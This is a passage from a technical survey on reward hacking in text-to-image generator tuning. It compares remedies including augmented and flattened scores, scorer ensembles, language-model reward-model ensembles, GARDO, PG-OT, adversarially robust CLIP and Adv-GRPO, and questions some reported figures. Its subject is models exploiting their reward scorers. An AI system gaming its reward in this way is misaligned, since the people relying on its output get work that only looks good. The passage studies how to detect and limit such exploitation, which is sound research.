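Random shifts and rotations are among the most effective priors in feature visualization. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to the scorer in FuseDream, replacing CLIP's similarity $s$ with its average over random alterations of the image:

$$s_{\text{Aug}}(c, x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s(c, x')\big]$$

The alterations $\pi$ change the colours, shift or resize the image, or blank out part of it. An adversarial pattern has to work on most of the altered copies to raise the average, which is much harder than fooling CLIP once. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after any of these changes. CLIP's training images also varied in colour and framing, so the altered copies are not unusual inputs for it.

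The gradient attack on plain CLIP similarity had little effect on the averaged score. In the dog-to-cat test, the search that produced a cat raised plain similarity about as much as the adversarial search did, so in this example averaging removed the exploit with almost no loss in plain similarity.

Weight tuning probably benefits less from these alterations, because static that depends on one picture's exact pixels is already hard to reuse across prompts. Its exploits are often stronger colours, lettering or a change of style, and the alterations don't remove these. For example, if each copy's colours are strengthened or weakened by a random factor that averages 1, an image with 20% stronger colours still has 20% stronger colours on average. A scorer that rewards saturation therefore still gives it a higher score.

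CLIP would be a good scorer for testing this. Clark and colleagues briefly tried tuning a generator on plain CLIP similarity, and image quality deteriorated after many steps. If averaging only delayed the deterioration, the remaining exploits would presumably survive a shift or a change of colour.

### Flattening the score

RSA-FT is the method that Kim and Sim use to train a generator against a flattened score, the lowest score near each image. Each training step works as follows:

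1. Generate an image $x_0$ from a prompt and a noise sample.
2. Find the small change to the image that lowers the score fastest, $\delta = -\rho\, \nabla_x r / \|\nabla_x r\|$.
3. Find the small change to the generator's weights that lowers the score fastest, $\epsilon = -\rho_w \nabla_\theta r / \|\nabla_\theta r\|$.
4. Apply both changes, compute the gradient of the score there, and use it to update the original weights $\theta$.

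The objective is therefore

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r\big(x_0(\theta + \epsilon) + \delta,\; c\big)\big]$$

The change to the weights comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that prefers solutions whose neighbours are nearly as good.

Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four gradient-based tuning methods and trained on HPSv2. DRTune and ReFL both backpropagate through only part of the denoising. The scores are averages over the HPSv2 test prompts.

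| Generator | Tuning method | HPSv2.1, plain | HPSv2.1, with RSA-FT | PickScore, plain | PickScore, with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 23.57 | | 20.55 | |
| | DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| | AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| | ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| | DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | none | 28.92 | | 22.56 | |
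| | ReFL | 31.21 | 32.66 | 22.66 | 23.08 |
| | DRTune | 32.36 | 33.74 | 22.78 | 22.94 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | none | 30.48 | | 22.40 | |
| | ReFL | 31.22 | 31.43 | 22.37 | 22.41 |
| | DRTune | 31.31 | 31.86 | 22.33 | 22.41 |

The held-out PickScore rose in every comparison, as Kim and Sim predicted, but so did HPSv2.1, the newer version of the training scorer. A method that only restrained the generator should lower the training score or at least slow its rise. Part of the benefit may therefore come from better optimization.

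AlignProp is the clearest case, because without RSA-FT it had barely learned to raise its score from the scorer. It sometimes backpropagates through many denoising steps, and Clark and colleagues found that gradients explode when this happens, so RSA-FT may simply have made training more stable. With RSA-FT, AlignProp gained about 0.12 points of PickScore per point of HPSv2.1, the same rate as plain ReFL.

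The results for Stable Diffusion XL are better evidence of less reward hacking. With ReFL, RSA-FT raised the gain in PickScore per point of HPSv2.1 from 0.04 to 0.14. On Stable Diffusion 3, plain tuning lowered PickScore slightly, and RSA-FT brought it back to about its level before tuning. With DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5, RSA-FT slightly lowered the PickScore gain per point of HPSv2.1.

The size of the changes is also puzzling. Kim and Sim tried three values of $\rho$ and chose 0.01. If this is the length of the change to the whole image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, then spreading it evenly over a 512 × 512 image changes each value by about 0.00001, roughly 1/350 of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The score would have to be extremely jagged for so small a change to alter the gradient much. A shift toward saturated colours is far larger, and a scorer that rewards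 it steadily would still reward it after flattening.

Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images from the larger generators, with and without RSA-FT. Across the four combinations of generator and tuning method, people preferred the appearance of the RSA-FT images 57% to 65% of the time, and their fit to the prompt 57% to 68% of the time. Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive. It didn't include AlignProp, where the scores improved most. The RSA-FT images also had higher HPSv2.1 scores in all four combinations, so people may have preferred them because the generator had learned more of the human preferences that HPSv2 predicts correctly.

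Saving checkpoints throughout both runs and having people compare images from the plain and RSA-FT runs at the same HPSv2.1 score would distinguish the two explanations. If people preferred the RSA-FT images, flattening would have produced better images for the same score. If they had no preference, RSA-FT would mainly be a better optimizer, and longer training with it could eventually lead to the same exploits.

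## Whether combining several scorers limits overoptimization

Flattening a score or applying dropout inside the scorer still leaves a single scorer to exploit. Many researchers instead combine several scorers into an ensemble, hoping that an image that exploits one won't exploit the others. An ensemble helps less when its scorers often make the same mistakes.

### How shared errors limit an average

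Suppose each of $K$ scorers gives an image its true quality plus an error. Every error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two scorers have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big)$$

With four scorers, the variance falls to $0.25\sigma^2$ if $\rho = 0$, but only to $0.85\sigma^2$ if $\rho = 0.8$. Adding more scorers at $\rho = 0.8$ cannot bring it below $0.8\sigma^2$.

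Optimization makes these errors matter more because it favours images that the scorers overrate. If we picked the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good images, and each scorer's errors were normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a single scorer would overrate the winner by about $3.2\sigma$. The average of four scorers would overrate it by $1.6\sigma$ if their errors were independent, but by $3.0\sigma$ if the correlation between their errors were $\rho = 0.8$.

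Averaging also changes which errors are left to exploit. At $\rho = 0.3$, errors shared by all the scorers make up 30% of a single scorer's error variance but 63% of the error variance for an average of four. The formula assumes $\rho$ is the same for all pictures. Scorers whose errors differ on ordinary pictures might still all overrate very saturated ones, and tuning would then favor those.

### Mean, minimum and mean minus spread

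Scores can be averaged, but two more cautious rules are to take the lowest score or to subtract the spread between the scorers from their mean. The table shows all three rules applied to invented scores, with the standard deviation as the spread.

| Image | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Exploit of one scorer | 1.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
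| Exploit of all three | 1.0, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The mean ranks the one-scorer exploit above the natural image because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The two cautious rules rank the one-scorer exploit last. All three rules rank the shared exploit first because the scorers give it similarly high scores, which don't reveal that it is an exploit.

Both cautious rules can rank a very good picture below the natural image if one scorer underrates it, as with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. *ReNO* gives typical ranges of 0.2 to 0.4 for HPSv2 and 20 to 30 for PickScore, so the minimum of the raw scores would always be HPSv2's and PickScore would have no influence.

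### Reward-model ensembles for language models

The most systematic tests of these rules come from language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They labelled pairs of answers with this model, then trained five much smaller reward models on the labels. The five started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, differing only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

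They compared the mean, the minimum and a version of the spread penalty that uses the variance:

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \Big(R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j R_j\Big)^2$$

They used $\lambda = 0.5$ for their main results. In the invented example, this gives the one-scorer exploit a score of 0.586, just below the natural image's. If every score were a tenth as large, the variance would be a hundredth as large and the exploit would score higher than the natural image, so $\lambda$ has to suit the scale of the scores.

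In the first test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the ensemble chose one. Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance penalty. The mean also worked when the labels were clean. When the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators, the mean led to overoptimization, but the minimum and the variance penalty still did not.

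Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance across the ensemble reduced overoptimization, but removing it also required a KL penalty. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce quality. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which made the final answers considerably worse according to the gold model. The ensemble removes some exploits, so a much weaker KL penalty is sufficient.

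The reward models in an ensemble may not need separate networks. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one shared network. The gold score rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model, but the version with three output layers counteracted the fall.

One likely reason that combining the smaller models helped, despite how much they had in common, is that the gold model produced their training labels, so the labels reflected everything that affected the gold model's scores. The smaller models' mistakes were then mostly estimation errors, which depend partly on chance and differ between copies. Image scorers can also omit qualities that people care about, and five copies of such a scorer would all omit the same ones.

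### ReNO's four scorers

*ReNO* adjusts a generator's starting noise to maximize a weighted sum of CLIP similarity, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, and it reports results for every combination of these scorers. The table below gives results for the SD-Turbo generator. Attribute binding measures whether colours, shapes and textures appear on the right objects, averaged over those three categories.

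| Scorers optimized | Attribute binding | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | 5.65 |
| CLIP | 0.625 | 5.48 |
| PickScore | 0.588 | 5.71 |
| HPSv2 | 0.625 | 5.75 |
| ImageReward | 0.705 | 5.61 |
| PickScore and HPSv2 | 0.631 | 5.78 |
| HPSv2 and ImageReward | 0.715 | 5.69 |
| PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward | 0.718 | 5.71 |
| All four | 0.718 | 5.70 |

ImageReward alone gives more than 90% of the gain in attribute binding, but it slightly lowers the aesthetic score. Adding HPSv2 corrects this. PickScore adds little to HPSv2, as one might expect, since both are built on the same CLIP ViT-H/14 network. CLIP adds nothing to the other three. In Fort and Whitaker's image synthesis, adding second and third CLIP models also helped only marginally.

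Combining scorers helps here mainly because one measures what another leaves out. There is less evidence that their errors cancel out. ImageReward's lead may also be partly an artefact of the benchmark, which checks attribute binding with a version of BLIP, the network ImageReward is built on.

The unequal weights reduce the benefit further. Once each scorer's usual range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the weights are 4 for ImageReward, 1 for HPSv2, 1 for CLIP and 0.5 for PickScore, so ImageReward has 62% of the total. If the rescaled scores had independent errors, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average would have an error variance of $0.43\sigma^2$, about what two or three equally weighted scorers would give.

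*ReNO* also leaves one scorer at a time out of the optimization and checks whether that scorer's score still rises. On SD-Turbo, it rose for 80% of images when CLIP was left out, 90% for ImageReward, 91% for PickScore and 95% for HPSv2. The HPSv2 result is the weakest evidence of real improvement, because the search was still maximizing PickScore. The ImageReward result is stronger, because ImageReward is built on BLIP and the other three scorers are not. But an image can score well on all four without people liking it. The user study tested only the full combination, so it doesn't show whether people prefer images optimized with all four scorers to images optimized with ImageReward alone.

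### What happens to qualities the scorers omit

As tuning pressure increases, an omitted quality $u$ rises or falls with its covariance with the reward. For a weighted sum of scorers, that covariance is itself a sum:

$$\text{Cov}\Big(u, \sum_k w_k r_k\Big) = \sum_k w_k\, \text{Cov}(u, r_k)$$

A scorer that rewards $u$ can therefore offset one that penalizes it. If no scorer responds to $u$, every term is zero and the combination doesn't respond to it either.

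In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, training with GenEval as the only reward led to missing backgrounds. Adding HPS as a second reward preserved the requested objects and brought back richer scenes, presumably because HPS gives higher scores to pictures with a background. This made the reward hacking milder and delayed it, but the shortcuts could still take over with long enough training. The paper also recommends early stopping.

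Part of the delay may be slower learning. In the same work, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.976 after 300 iterations of tuning on GenEval alone. With CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval weighted equally, it reached 0.924 on GenEval, and its HPSv2.1 score was 0.313 instead of 0.364. A generator that has improved less on every score has had less opportunity to exploit any of them. Comparing pictures at equal GenEval scores would separate this effect from the benefit of adding scorers.

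Hong and colleagues tested a similar pair, HPS and an object detector, on two sizes of Janus-Pro. Training the larger generator on either reward alone made its pictures less realistic, but training it on both made them more realistic.

| Tuned on | Realism, 1 billion parameters | Realism, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.355 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.517 |
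| HPS and object detector | 0.481 | 0.570 |
| Four rewards (T2I-R1) | 0.495 | 0.593 |

The earlier method T2I-R1 adds ORM and a question-answering model to the same two rewards. It does slightly better than the pair alone, but the difference may have causes other than the added rewards. Still, these results are more favourable to ensembles than Hong and colleagues' conclusion that combining rewards only partly mitigates the problem.

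They base that verdict largely on the pictures. Training on both scorers still favoured HPS, so the images remained oversaturated, and they still had malformed limbs and rackets. These flaws may have persisted because neither scorer reliably detects them. In their test on 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, the detector scored most pairs as ties, which leaves the ranking to HPS, and HPS did little better than chance. Adding more scorers of this kind would not help much. UnifiedReward, a vision-language model, might be more useful to include, because it tied on 92 pairs but preferred the clean image in 86 of the other 110.

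### GARDO: penalizing the images that scorers disagree about

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, uses extra scorers without adding them to the reward. The generator still trains on one scorer $\tilde{R}$. Two auxiliary scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, help to decide which images get a KL penalty. The method first converts each score into a win rate, the share of images in the batch that the image beats:

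$$w(y^i) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(y^i > y^j)$$

where $B$ is the number of images in the batch. It then measures how suspicious an image is by how much better it ranks with the training scorer than with the auxiliary scorers $\hat{R}_n$:

$$U(x^i) = w\big(\tilde{R}(x^i)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} w\big(\hat{R}_n(x^i)\big)$$

An image that beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy, 20% on aesthetics and 10% on ImageReward has $U = 0.9 - 0.15 = 0.75$. Using ranks makes scores on different scales comparable.

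At first, only the 10% of images with the highest $U$ receive the KL penalty. This share grows by a tenth if the average $U$ of a batch exceeds every value from the previous 20 epochs, and shrinks by a tenth if the average falls below all of them. GARDO also resets the reference model regularly. To favour variety, it multiplies the advantage of each good image by that image's distance from the most similar image in the group.

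This test has the same weakness as the cautious rules. Suppose a batch contains only the three invented images from before, and the first scorer is the training scorer. The one-scorer exploit has $U = 0.67$, while the natural image and the shared exploit both have $U = -0.33$. The method would penalize the one-scorer exploit but treat the natural image and the shared exploit as equally trustworthy.

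He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text accuracy for 600 steps and on GenEval for 2,000. In the table, the penalty applied to every image has a weight of 0.01, and GARDO's penalty has a weight of 0.04.

| Trained on | Penalty | Training score | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | untuned | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| | none | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 |
| | every image | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 |
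| | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 |
| GenEval | untuned | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| | none | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 |
| | every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
| | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

GARDO reaches nearly the same training score as tuning without a penalty and avoids most of the damage to the held-out scores. On GenEval, both held-out scores still end below the untuned generator's. The table leaves out the aesthetic score and ImageReward. The GARDO paper lists them among the "unseen" measures, but GARDO uses them to choose which images to penalize, so they are not independent checks.

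In both tasks, the ordinary penalty gave better held-out scores than GARDO but a lower training score. Longer training with an ordinary penalty might close the gap in training score, as it did for text accuracy in *Flow-GRPO*, so GARDO's advantage may be mainly speed. GARDO also seems to help the model gain new abilities. After training on counts of one to nine objects, the model tuned with GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 27% with the ordinary penalty and 28% without a penalty.

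It is unclear how much of this comes from the scorers' disagreement. Even the simplest version of GARDO in these results combines the selective penalty with the regular resets, and the resets alone would speed up learning. A useful control would penalize a random 10% of images and keep everything else the same. If the held-out scores were just as good, the auxiliary scorers would be contributing little.

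He and colleagues also tried including the auxiliary scorers in the reward, with weights of 0.8 for text accuracy and 0.1 for each of the others. Text accuracy then rose much more slowly. This is an argument for using extra scorers as a check instead of a target, which also avoids directly rewarding the generator for exploiting them.

### Counting the images that improve on every scorer

The average score can rise even when many images get worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each image from the tuned generator with the untuned generator's image for the same prompt. The joint domination rate is the share of images that improve on every scorer, and the joint collapse rate is the share that get worse on every scorer.

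The experiments use four scorers: CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP. ICT measures how fully an image shows what the prompt describes, and HP predicts human preference. Both come from earlier work by the same researchers. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised CLIP by 7.27% and ICT by 6.16%, but lowered HPS by 2.78% and HP by 4.38%. ICT would have been a poor check on this run, because it rose along with the training score.

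Their method, PG-OT, first makes 50 images per prompt with the untuned generator. It keeps the scores of the images on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other image in the set matches or beats on every scorer while beating them on at least one. Training then moves the scores of new images toward this frontier. Optimal transport, a way of pairing two sets of points with the least total mismatch, determines which frontier point each new image moves toward.

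Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks the images for signs of collapse. If it finds any, the method drops the scorer judged to be the cause and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the reported run, it dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving only ICT and HP. The method then searches newly generated images for better frontier points.

The table gives the percentage of images that beat the untuned generator's, except in the last column, which gives the joint collapse rate. The weights are listed in the order ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS.

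| Tuned on | Better on ICT | Better on HP | Better on both | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 52.5 | 90.3 | 36.2 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Weighted sum, 1:1:1:1 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 26.6 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 50.8 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| PG-OT | 56.4 | 85.2 | 48.0 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

PG-OT does best on all three joint measures. The weighted sums of four scorers do no better than HP alone at improving all four scores, but fewer of their images get worse on all four.

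The table's figure of 36.2% for images that improve on both scorers looks wrong in the row for HP alone. In that row, 52.5% of images improve on ICT and 90.3% improve on HP, so at least 42.8% must improve on both. Different treatment of ties might explain the discrepancy. In the other three rows, the joint figure is close to the product of the two separate ones, which would be about 47% for HP alone. Ba and colleagues report an 11-point gain for PG-OT over HP alone, which may be much too large because it is calculated from the 36.2% figure.

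Human judgements are a better guide here. Ten annotators preferred PG-OT's images to those from HP alone 61% of the time, to the untuned generator's 76% of the time, and to those from the 2:3:2:3 weighted sum 80% of the time. PG-OT therefore seems to improve on the best single scorer, though by less than on the weighted sum. Tuning on the weighted sum seems to have done little or nothing for the pictures, since annotators preferred PG-OT's images to them about as often as to the untuned generator's.

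Dropping scorers seems to have been important. When PG-OT used only the precomputed frontier, 7.4% of images improved on all four scorers. Adding GPT-4o's checks raised this to 14.9%, even though these checks remove two of the four scorers from training. Ba and colleagues conclude that scorers are easier to exploit when they predict people's choices poorly. On their test data, CLIP predicted 60% of choices, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP about 88%. But one of the two test datasets comes from the same earlier work as ICT and HP, which may favour those two.

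It is also hard to tell which scorer caused a failure. For one prompt, human experts blamed HPS for a collapse that began at step 200. By the usual definition, a generator that exploits HPS should raise its HPS score, but the average HPS score for that prompt fell from 0.256 to 0.224 between steps 100 and 500, while ICT rose from 0.78 to 0.87.

### Whether a common target causes reward hacking

Ba and colleagues give a more general explanation of reward hacking. Prompts differ in the highest score a good picture can reach, and they argue that training toward one common target pushes some prompts past that ceiling. They write the usual loss as

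$$L(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R^k(x)$$

where $C$ is the common target. But $C$ is a constant, so it vanishes when the training method takes the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sum_k w_k \nabla_\theta R^k(x)$$

The updates are the same for every value of $C$. Replacing it with a different constant for each prompt would change nothing either.

The paper's appendix assumes that each prompt has a set of acceptable images and defines the ceiling as the highest score within that set. An image counts as hacked if at least one of its scores is above the ceiling and its quality is below that of every acceptable image. The appendix also includes a proposition that when $C$ is above the ceiling, training pushes the total score past it and quality falls below the acceptable minimum.

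The appendix gives no derivation for this last step. An image that scores above the ceiling must lie outside the acceptable set, but it is certain to be worse only if the set contains every image of sufficient quality. Under that assumption the conclusion holds, but for any value of $C$. A loss of this form keeps falling as the score rises past $C$, so a low target wouldn't stop training either.

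A ceiling does matter if the loss penalizes the distance from it. Ba and colleagues tested such a loss, with a separate ceiling $b_k$ for each scorer and prompt:

$$L(x) = \sum_k \big(b_k - R^k(x)\big)^2$$

When a loss accounts for each scorer's ceiling, its gradient shrinks to zero at the ceiling and reverses above it. If ignoring the ceilings were the main cause of reward hacking, this loss should have done much better than a weighted sum of the scores. But only 10.8% of its images improved on all four scorers, compared with 12.7% for an equally weighted sum, and 6.7% got worse on all four, compared with 3.2%.

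PG-OT's frontier may help simply because the method uses better scorers and limits how far training pushes them. Its first targets are scores that the untuned generator already reached in 50 attempts, so early training resembles choosing the best of 50 ordinary pictures, which is a mild form of optimization. The later stage goes further, but with only ICT and HP, the two scorers that predict people's choices best. Training on a plain weighted sum of ICT and HP, and stopping at PG-OT's scores, would show whether the frontier adds anything else.

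## Whether retraining or correcting the scorer works better

Developers can change the scorer so that an exploit no longer gets a high score. Regularization restrains the search and ensembles add scorers, but both leave each scorer's mistakes in place. Developers can train the scorer on attacked images before tuning the generator, or correct it with the generator's own output during tuning.

### Training on the worst nearby image

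Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss on its training images. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, and then trains the network on the changed image. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, write the loss that training minimizes as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

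where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, usually too small to see.

For a preference scorer, the attacker would lower the score of the image people chose and raise the score of the other. If the score has a gradient of length $g$ near both images and each change has length at most $\epsilon$, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes roughly

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x_1) - s(x_2) - 2\epsilon g\big)$$

Suppose two images' scores differ by 2, which means an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. If an invisible change to each image can move its score by 0.5, the gap can shrink to 1 and the probability to 73%. Making the scorer less steep can reduce this loss. Flattening the score also uses the worst nearby image, but it doesn't change the scorer's weights.

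Adversarial training also changes what the gradient looks like. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its ordinary loss or accuracy, so ordinary training doesn't push them to highlight meaningful features. In adversarial training, the attack follows the gradient, so the loss depends on it. If faint static can sway the output, the attack adds static, which raises the loss. The network gets a lower loss by relying on features that a small change can't fake, such as a zebra's stripes, and its gradient then highlights those features.

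### Pictures from a robust classifier

Santurkar and colleagues used such a classifier to make pictures without a generator. They sampled a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the class, then raised the class score while limiting how far the image could change from the starting image. The results were recognizable, although the classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet. The same kind of search on an ordinary classifier easily produces static.

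Like fooling images, the pictures still scored well with another classifier without closely matching real photographs. Their Inception Score, which depends on how confidently that classifier labels them, was 259, compared with 233 for the generator BigGAN. But their FID, which measures distance from real photographs, was 36.0, compared with BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. A held-out scorer could overrate them for the same reason.

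Robustness also doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the right feature. Using one robust classifier for horses and zebras to alter images changed the background instead of the animal.

Kawar and colleagues used a robust classifier to guide a diffusion model. They trained the classifier on adversarially attacked noisy ImageNet images, stopping each attack as soon as it succeeded. In the table, precision measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall measures how much of the variety of real images they cover.

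| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

In a survey with 5,018 answers, people chose the robust classifier's image 40.4% of the time and the ordinary classifier's 32.4%, and otherwise saw no difference. The gain is modest, and the ordinary classifier had already halved the FID. Kawar and colleagues also applied the robust classifier at twice the strength of the ordinary one, because each did best at a different setting. Stronger guidance tends to raise precision and lower recall, so it may account for part of the difference.

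### Robust versions of CLIP

In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) applied adversarial training to CLIP, freezing the text encoder and training the image encoder on images with adversarial changes averaging about 1/255 per pixel value. They then used the retrained model in CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts curves until the drawing matches a caption. A separate CLIP model was used to pick each drawing's caption from a list of 100. It picked the correct caption for 1% of the drawings made with plain CLIP and 32% of those made with the retrained one.

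When CLIPDraw averaged the score over randomly altered copies of the drawing, those figures rose to 70% and 72%. With a second CLIP model, the figures still differed clearly, at 31% and 52%. Averaging therefore gives much, though perhaps not all, of the benefit of retraining.

When Ganz and Elad optimized pixels directly against the robust CLIP, the results tended to be colourful, artistic images. Training against changes of 1/255 does not penalize a network for scoring colourful images higher, because a visible change in colour is much larger.

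*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) added a second kind of training example to correct CLIP on images far from any photograph. Ganz and Elad optimized random noise to match a caption, then trained CLIP to give the result a low similarity to the caption and the real photograph a high one. With this addition, the FID of pictures made by pixel optimization fell from 47.6 to 26.7. They also tested the new model, CLIP-JEM, as a scorer for edited photographs. In this test, an attacker changed each pixel value by up to 2/255 to lower the scores of good edits and raise those of the others.

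| Image | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph edited as requested | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited photograph | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

The attack made plain CLIP score noise above a good edit. CLIP-JEM kept all three in the right order.

Nobody appears to have trained a preference scorer adversarially and then tuned a generator on it. Kim and Sim consider an equally robust preference scorer impractical because it would need a very expressive network and a lot of labelled data. Ganz and Elad worried that fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images would make it forget what it had learned from 400 million image-text pairs, so they kept the changes small. Their fine-tuning needed only eight GPUs.

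*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) comes closer to a preference scorer. It fine-tunes a robust CLIP on people's judgements of which of two images looks more like a third. The resulting metric is about as accurate as DreamSim, a leading measure of image similarity, and also resists attacks. The same method might be practical for preferences, since fine-tuning PickScore took less than an hour. It would probably make the score less sensitive to small adversarial changes in an image, but a robust PickScore would still reward whatever visible styles people chose in its training data.

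### Updating the scorer during tuning

Adv-GRPO, the method in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, retrains the scorer while it tunes the generator, Stable Diffusion 3. A stronger generator, Qwen-Image, makes eight reference images for each prompt. The scorer $R$ learns to separate these from the tuned generator's images by minimizing

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x_r}[\log R(x_r)] - \mathbb{E}_{x_g}[\log(1 - R(x_g))]$$

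where $x_r$ is a reference image and $x_g$ a generated one. With PickScore as the scorer, the method updates only the last two layers of the image encoder, and only when the generated images outscore the references on average.

A second version uses DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions or labels. The method freezes DINOv2 and trains a small classifier on its outputs, weighting the whole image at 0.7 and randomly chosen patches at 0.3. The classifier gets ten updates for every update of the generator.

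In principle, the generator doesn't have to chase the scorer forever. If $q(x)$ is the probability of an image among the references and $p(x)$ its probability under the generator, the best possible scorer is

$$R^*(x) = \frac{q(x)}{q(x) + p(x)}$$

Suppose this scorer detects only whether an image is oversaturated, and that 20% of generated images are, compared with 1% of references. An oversaturated image then scores $0.01/0.21 \approx 0.05$. As oversaturation becomes rarer among generated images, the score of an oversaturated image rises. When the two rates are equal, every image scores 0.5, and the generator can't raise its score by changing its images.

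Training did not reach this balance. *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports that the generated images outscored the references throughout. Under the rule for updating PickScore, this is a sign of hacking, but the gap was present from the start, so it may only mean that PickScore underrates Qwen-Image's pictures. The small updates and the limit of 1,000 iterations probably did more to keep training stable. In a longer run, the generator could still return to an exploit it had dropped, because the scorer trains on current images and might no longer penalize that exploit.

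Twelve experts compared the results. Each comparison used 100 prompts, and three experts judged each pair. Flow-GRPO is the same kind of tuning with a fixed reward.

| Adv-GRPO trained with | Compared with | Judged on | Preferred Adv-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | quality | 70.0% |
| PickScore | untuned generator | aesthetics | 72.6% |
| DINOv2 | untuned generator | aesthetics | 72.4% |
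| DINOv2 | Flow-GRPO on DINO similarity | quality | 66.3% |
| DINOv2 | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | quality | 93.5% |

The first comparison is the most informative because the two generators had almost the same PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, yet people preferred the images from the run that had corrected the scorer. Tuning on PickScore still lowered image quality compared with the untuned generator, so the correction reduced the hacking but didn't eliminate it. The DINOv2 version improved quality, aesthetics and fit to the prompt. It also beat a fixed reward for similarity to the references, which suggests that retraining the classifier helps.

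A text-recognition rule can't be retrained, so for that reward the method leaves the rule unchanged and adds a second scorer, CLIP similarity to a reference image. People preferred the resulting images to Flow-GRPO's on aesthetics 85.3% of the time, and both methods had a text accuracy of 0.91.

The scorer learns from Qwen-Image's pictures instead of people's judgements, so it also learns that model's quirks. When the references were anime pictures, the generator learned to draw anime. If Qwen-Image makes skin too smooth, the scorer will learn that smooth skin is good. It may also pick up faint traces of Qwen-Image that nobody can see. Plain fine-tuning on the references did worse than Adv-GRPO, losing more than 70% of comparisons on quality and aesthetics, so Adv-GRPO does more than copy the references. Even so, a generator that produced better images than the references would lose reward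 for differing from them.

### A scorer for malformed objects

Hong and colleagues leave the existing scorers as they are and add one for the defect they miss. ArtifactReward asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

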